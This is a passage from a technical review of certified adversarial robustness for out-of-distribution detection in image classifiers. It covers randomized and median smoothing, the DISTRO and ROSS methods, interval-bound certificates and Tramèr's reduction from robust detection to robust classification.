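where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. If the average confidence in a class is 10% and the attacker can move the image by one $\sigma$, the average can't exceed 39%.

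The bound limits the Euclidean length of the change. On a CIFAR image, a per-pixel budget of 1/255 allows a length of up to 0.22, and 8/255 allows up to 1.74. The bound also applies to the exact average, which nobody can compute. In practice, the certificate uses confidence limits estimated from random samples, as the formula in *Position* (2025) shows, so it holds only with high probability. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that this usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of samples per input.

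Franco and colleagues derived a looser bound for OOD inputs. If the smoothed classifier gives its top class a probability $p$ above one half, then no class can exceed

$$p+\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

for any change shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. For $p=0.6$ this gives 80%. Above $p\approx0.66$, the bound passes 100% and carries no information, so the theorem is useful only in a narrow range of starting confidences. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, not the network underneath it.

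Their full detector, DISTRO, adds to ProoD's design a diffusion model, which is an image generator that learns to remove noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that ordinary networks do badly on noisy images, which is a problem for smoothing. One remedy is to train the network on noisy images, and another is to clean the images first with a diffusion model. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) took the second approach with an off-the-shelf model and reported the best certified results at the time for changes of length up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. That range includes all changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, but not all changes of up to 8/255.

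DISTRO adds noise, removes it in a single step, classifies the result and combines the classifier's confidence with the output of a discriminator certified by interval bounds. Franco and colleagues report that its average over all their detection metrics was about 13% higher on CIFAR-10 and 5% higher on CIFAR-100 than that of earlier methods. This average mixes clean, attacked and certified results, so it doesn't show how much the guarantee improved. The per-pixel guarantee still comes from the discriminator, as in ProoD.

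*Beyond Classification* (2025) evaluates the same denoising pipeline when a vision model's features are used for other tasks. A feature-distance score could in principle use those features instead, but it would need a different certificate because it isn't a probability.

### Median smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies averages of bounded functions, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes. A Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit, so a few noisy copies with very large distances could shift the average by any amount. The median avoids this problem, and *Detection as Regression* (2020) used it to certify an object detector, which must output box coordinates as well as labels. In one configuration, the detector had 90.0% precision and 20.8% recall on unaltered images, and its certified precision and recall were 28.7% and 10.2%.

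The proof turns the score into yes-or-no questions. For any number $t$, the function that equals 1 when $S>t$ and 0 otherwise is bounded, so the smoothing bound applies to it. Let $t$ be the value that a share $\Phi(\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma)$ of the noisy scores around $x$ do not exceed. At most $\Phi(-\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma)$ of them exceed $t$, and after the attacker moves the image by $\delta$, that share is at most

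$$\Phi\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}+\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\Big)=\frac12.$$

The new median therefore can't be higher than $t$.

For a CIFAR image with $\sigma=0.1$ and a budget of 1/255, the ratio $\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$ is 2.17, so the median can rise at most to the 98.5th percentile of the original noisy scores. About 200 noisy copies are enough to bound that percentile with 95% confidence. At 2/255, only about one noisy score in 145,000 lies above the relevant percentile, and the detector needs more than 400,000 copies. At 8/255, the ratio is 17, and no realistic number of copies would be enough.

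More noise lowers the ratio but also destroys image detail. To reach a ratio of 3 at 8/255, $\sigma$ would have to be 0.58, more than half the brightness range.

### Synergistic smoothing

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, apply median smoothing to existing OOD scores without retraining the network. Their method, ROSS, makes 25 noisy copies of each image with $\sigma=0.1$ and scores each one. It then computes the median $m$ of the scores and their median absolute deviation $D$, which measures how far a typical score lies from the median. Scores of OOD images tend to spread more under noise, so ROSS rewards stability:

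$$S_{\mathrm{ROSS}}=\min(S_{95},m)+\max(0,\,m-S_{95})\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{D}\Big),$$

with $\lambda=0.05$. Here $S_{95}$ is the value that 95% of in-distribution validation images exceed. The condition $m>S_{95}$ stops ROSS from rewarding images with stable but very low scores.

The base scores were the highest class probability, two other scores computed from the logits, and fDBD, which estimates how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes. Stoica and colleagues did not report results for Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour scores. They compared ROSS with PRO, which takes a few adversarial steps to lower every image's score before using that score for detection. The table gives AUROC in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

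| Detector | OOD attacked, 2/255 | OOD attacked, 4/255 | OOD attacked, 8/255 | In-distribution attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fDBD | 69.5 | 43.5 | 17.9 | 35.5 |
| fDBD with PRO | 74.9 | 47.6 | 19.6 | 54.1 |
| fDBD with ROSS | 81.0 | 74.6 | 58.8 | 59.1 |

When the attack altered OOD images by 8/255 on CIFAR-100, ROSS raised fDBD's AUROC from 11.0% to 44.7%, which is still below chance.

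Stoica and colleagues measured this robustness but did not prove it. With 25 copies, the median-smoothing bound could certify robustness to changes of at most about half of 1/255 per pixel value, at 95% confidence. Their attacks took 40 steps along the gradient of the base score at the image itself, but the detector scores noisy copies of the image. The noise vector in each copy is typically about three times as long as the largest 8/255 perturbation.

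Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack on the full ROSS score that averages gradients over five noise draws at 4/255. It was weaker than the simpler attack, leaving the AUROC about three points higher. They cite earlier work in which averaging helped only for much larger noise, and conclude that the simpler attack is close to optimal. But an attack on the real score should do at least as well as one on a stand-in, so the result may only mean that five draws gave a poor gradient. Averaging over hundreds of draws with more steps would be a better test.

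The stability reward may also matter less than it seems. If the threshold is $S_{95}$, an image passes under ROSS exactly when its median passes, whatever the value of $D$. The reward can change AUROC, but not which images pass at that threshold. With enough noisy copies, the median certificate could therefore apply to ROSS's decisions.

Smoothing lowers performance when there is no attack. With the logit-based GEN score, clean AUROC fell from 91.2% at $\sigma=0.025$ to 84.7% at 0.1 and 58.8% at 0.25. The reported running time was only slightly higher, at 11.43 milliseconds per image compared with 9.6 for the plain highest-class-probability score, because the graphics card processed the 25 copies in parallel. On a card that is already fully loaded, the time per image would probably be much closer to 25 times the original.

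### Certificates for feature distances

Nobody appears to have published a certificate for a score based on feature distance. CCU, an earlier method that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, involves a Mahalanobis-type distance, but that distance measures how much the attacker has changed the image. CCU's guarantee was vacuous under the per-pixel budget they used.

Interval bounds would extend to feature distances easily. If feature $i$ must stay between $\underline h_i$ and $\overline h_i$, its squared distance from the class mean is at least

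$$\sum_i\max\big(0,\ \underline h_i-\mu_{c,i},\ \mu_{c,i}-\overline h_i\big)^2.$$

The detector is certified on that image if this sum exceeds the squared acceptance radius for every class. Franco and colleagues note that interval bounds become very wide in larger models. In a deep network trained without interval bounds, the intervals would probably contain every class mean, and the sum would be zero.

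Another approach uses the Lipschitz constant $K$ from the discussion of tight clusters. Moving the features by $g$ requires a pixel change of at least $g/K$. The easiest way to bound $K$ is to multiply together the most that each layer can amplify a change. If 18 layers can each double a change, the product is 262,144. With $g=10$, the certified length is 0.00004, about a hundredth of the length of a 1/255 change to one pixel value.

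A tighter estimate of $K$ would not be enough to certify an ordinary network. Chen and colleagues and Fort lowered Mahalanobis AUROC below chance with changes of 1/255, so for many images the claim that a certificate would have to prove is false. The network itself must amplify input changes less. The Mahalanobis score is also harder to bound because it gives extra weight to low-variance directions, and that weight grows as classes collapse. A simple bound has to assume that the attacker's whole change lands in the most heavily weighted direction.

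Median smoothing needs no bound on $K$, and it applies unchanged to a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score. At 1/255 on CIFAR images it would take only a few hundred forward passes. However, the certificate replaces the median with a high percentile, so the bound is loose when the noisy scores are widely spread. Stoica and colleagues found that scores are more spread out for OOD images, so the bound would be loosest for the images it is meant to reject.

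An engineer could also rescale a distance score to between 0 and 1 and multiply it by ProoD's $q$. The product can't exceed $q$, so the discriminator's certificate also applies to it. If an attacker moved the features to a class mean, detection would then depend only on the discriminator, which separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with a clean AUROC of 62.9%.

### From a robust detector to a slow robust classifier

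A theorem about adversarial examples sets a limit on what detectors can be expected to achieve. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every perturbed version within $\epsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$:

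1. Run the detector on the input $\hat x$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and output that input's label.
3. If there is none, output a random label.

Suppose the attacker moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, and so within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The detector is robust within that distance, so an accepted input must have the correct label. The argument comes from coding theory, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

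The classifier is slow because step 2 has to search a whole ball around the input, which is hard with a nonconvex network. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ gives a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$. He concludes that detection is about as hard as classification with half the perturbation budget, unless unlimited computation at test time makes robust classification much easier. He finds little evidence for that, since robust training appears to be limited mainly by a lack of data.

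Tramèr used the theorem as a quick plausibility check on 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The table shows four of the detectors discussed earlier, with robust accuracy in percent.

| Detector | Data and budget | Claimed, with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and dropout, Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, length 2.7 | at least 43 | 36 |
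| Local intrinsic dimensionality, Ma and colleagues | MNIST, length 4.2 | at least 99 | 72 |
| Mahalanobis, Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 20/255 | at least 81 | 59 |
| Odds test | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | at least 66 | 79 |

Most of the claims were based on tests with fixed attacks that ignored the detector. The odds test passes the check, but Tramèr and colleagues had already broken it with a dedicated attack in 2020, so a claim that passes can still be wrong.

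### What the reduction implies for OOD inputs

The theorem covers altered images of known classes and doesn't carry over directly to altered images of unknown ones. Suppose a single number describes each image, cats lie between 0 and 1, dogs between 1 and 2, and all OOD images above 10. If the attacker can change the number by 1, a threshold at 5 detects every attacked OOD image, but no classifier can be robust on images near the boundary between cats and dogs. The same contrast appears on real data. GOOD classified 96.3% of SVHN images correctly while guaranteeing an AUROC of at least 97% on every OOD set tested at an attack budget of 0.03. A classifier trained with interval bounds to resist attacks that change its predicted label reached only 85.2% clean accuracy at a smaller budget of 0.01.

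Lee and colleagues designed their Mahalanobis score to detect both out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial examples. A detector like this faces Tramèr's limit when it has to catch altered images of known classes.

The same ball argument also gives a result about OOD detection alone. Start with a score $S$ and define a new score that takes the best value nearby:

$$S'(x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon/2}S(x+\delta).$$

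If an attacker moves an in-distribution image by up to $\epsilon/2$, the original is still within the radius $\epsilon/2$ that $S'$ searches, so $S'$ is at least the original's score under $S$. If the attacker moves an OOD image by up to $\epsilon/2$, every point that $S'$ searches lies within $\epsilon$ of the original, so $S'$ is at most the highest value of $S$ within that distance. The AUROC of $S'$ when the attacker alters both kinds of image by up to $\epsilon/2$ is therefore at least the AUROC of $S$ when the attacker alters only OOD images by up to $\epsilon$.

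In the threshold example used earlier for adversarial training, the gap between in-distribution and OOD images was 2.2. A detector can withstand changes of almost 2.2 if the attacker alters only OOD images, but only 1.1 if the attacker alters both kinds. So a detector claimed to be robust to attacks on OOD images alone withstands only about half the stated budget when the attacker can also alter in-distribution images to get them rejected.

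Computing $S'$ exactly is as slow as Tramèr's search. If the network was trained with interval bounds, the detector can instead use the interval bound at $\epsilon/2$ as its score, and the same inequalities hold. With GOOD's SVHN network, this score would take one pass of intervals to compute and would guarantee an AUROC of at least 98.1% against CIFAR-10 images, even with both the SVHN and CIFAR-10 images perturbed by up to 0.015. This guarantee follows from the published figure, but nobody seems to have built such a detector.
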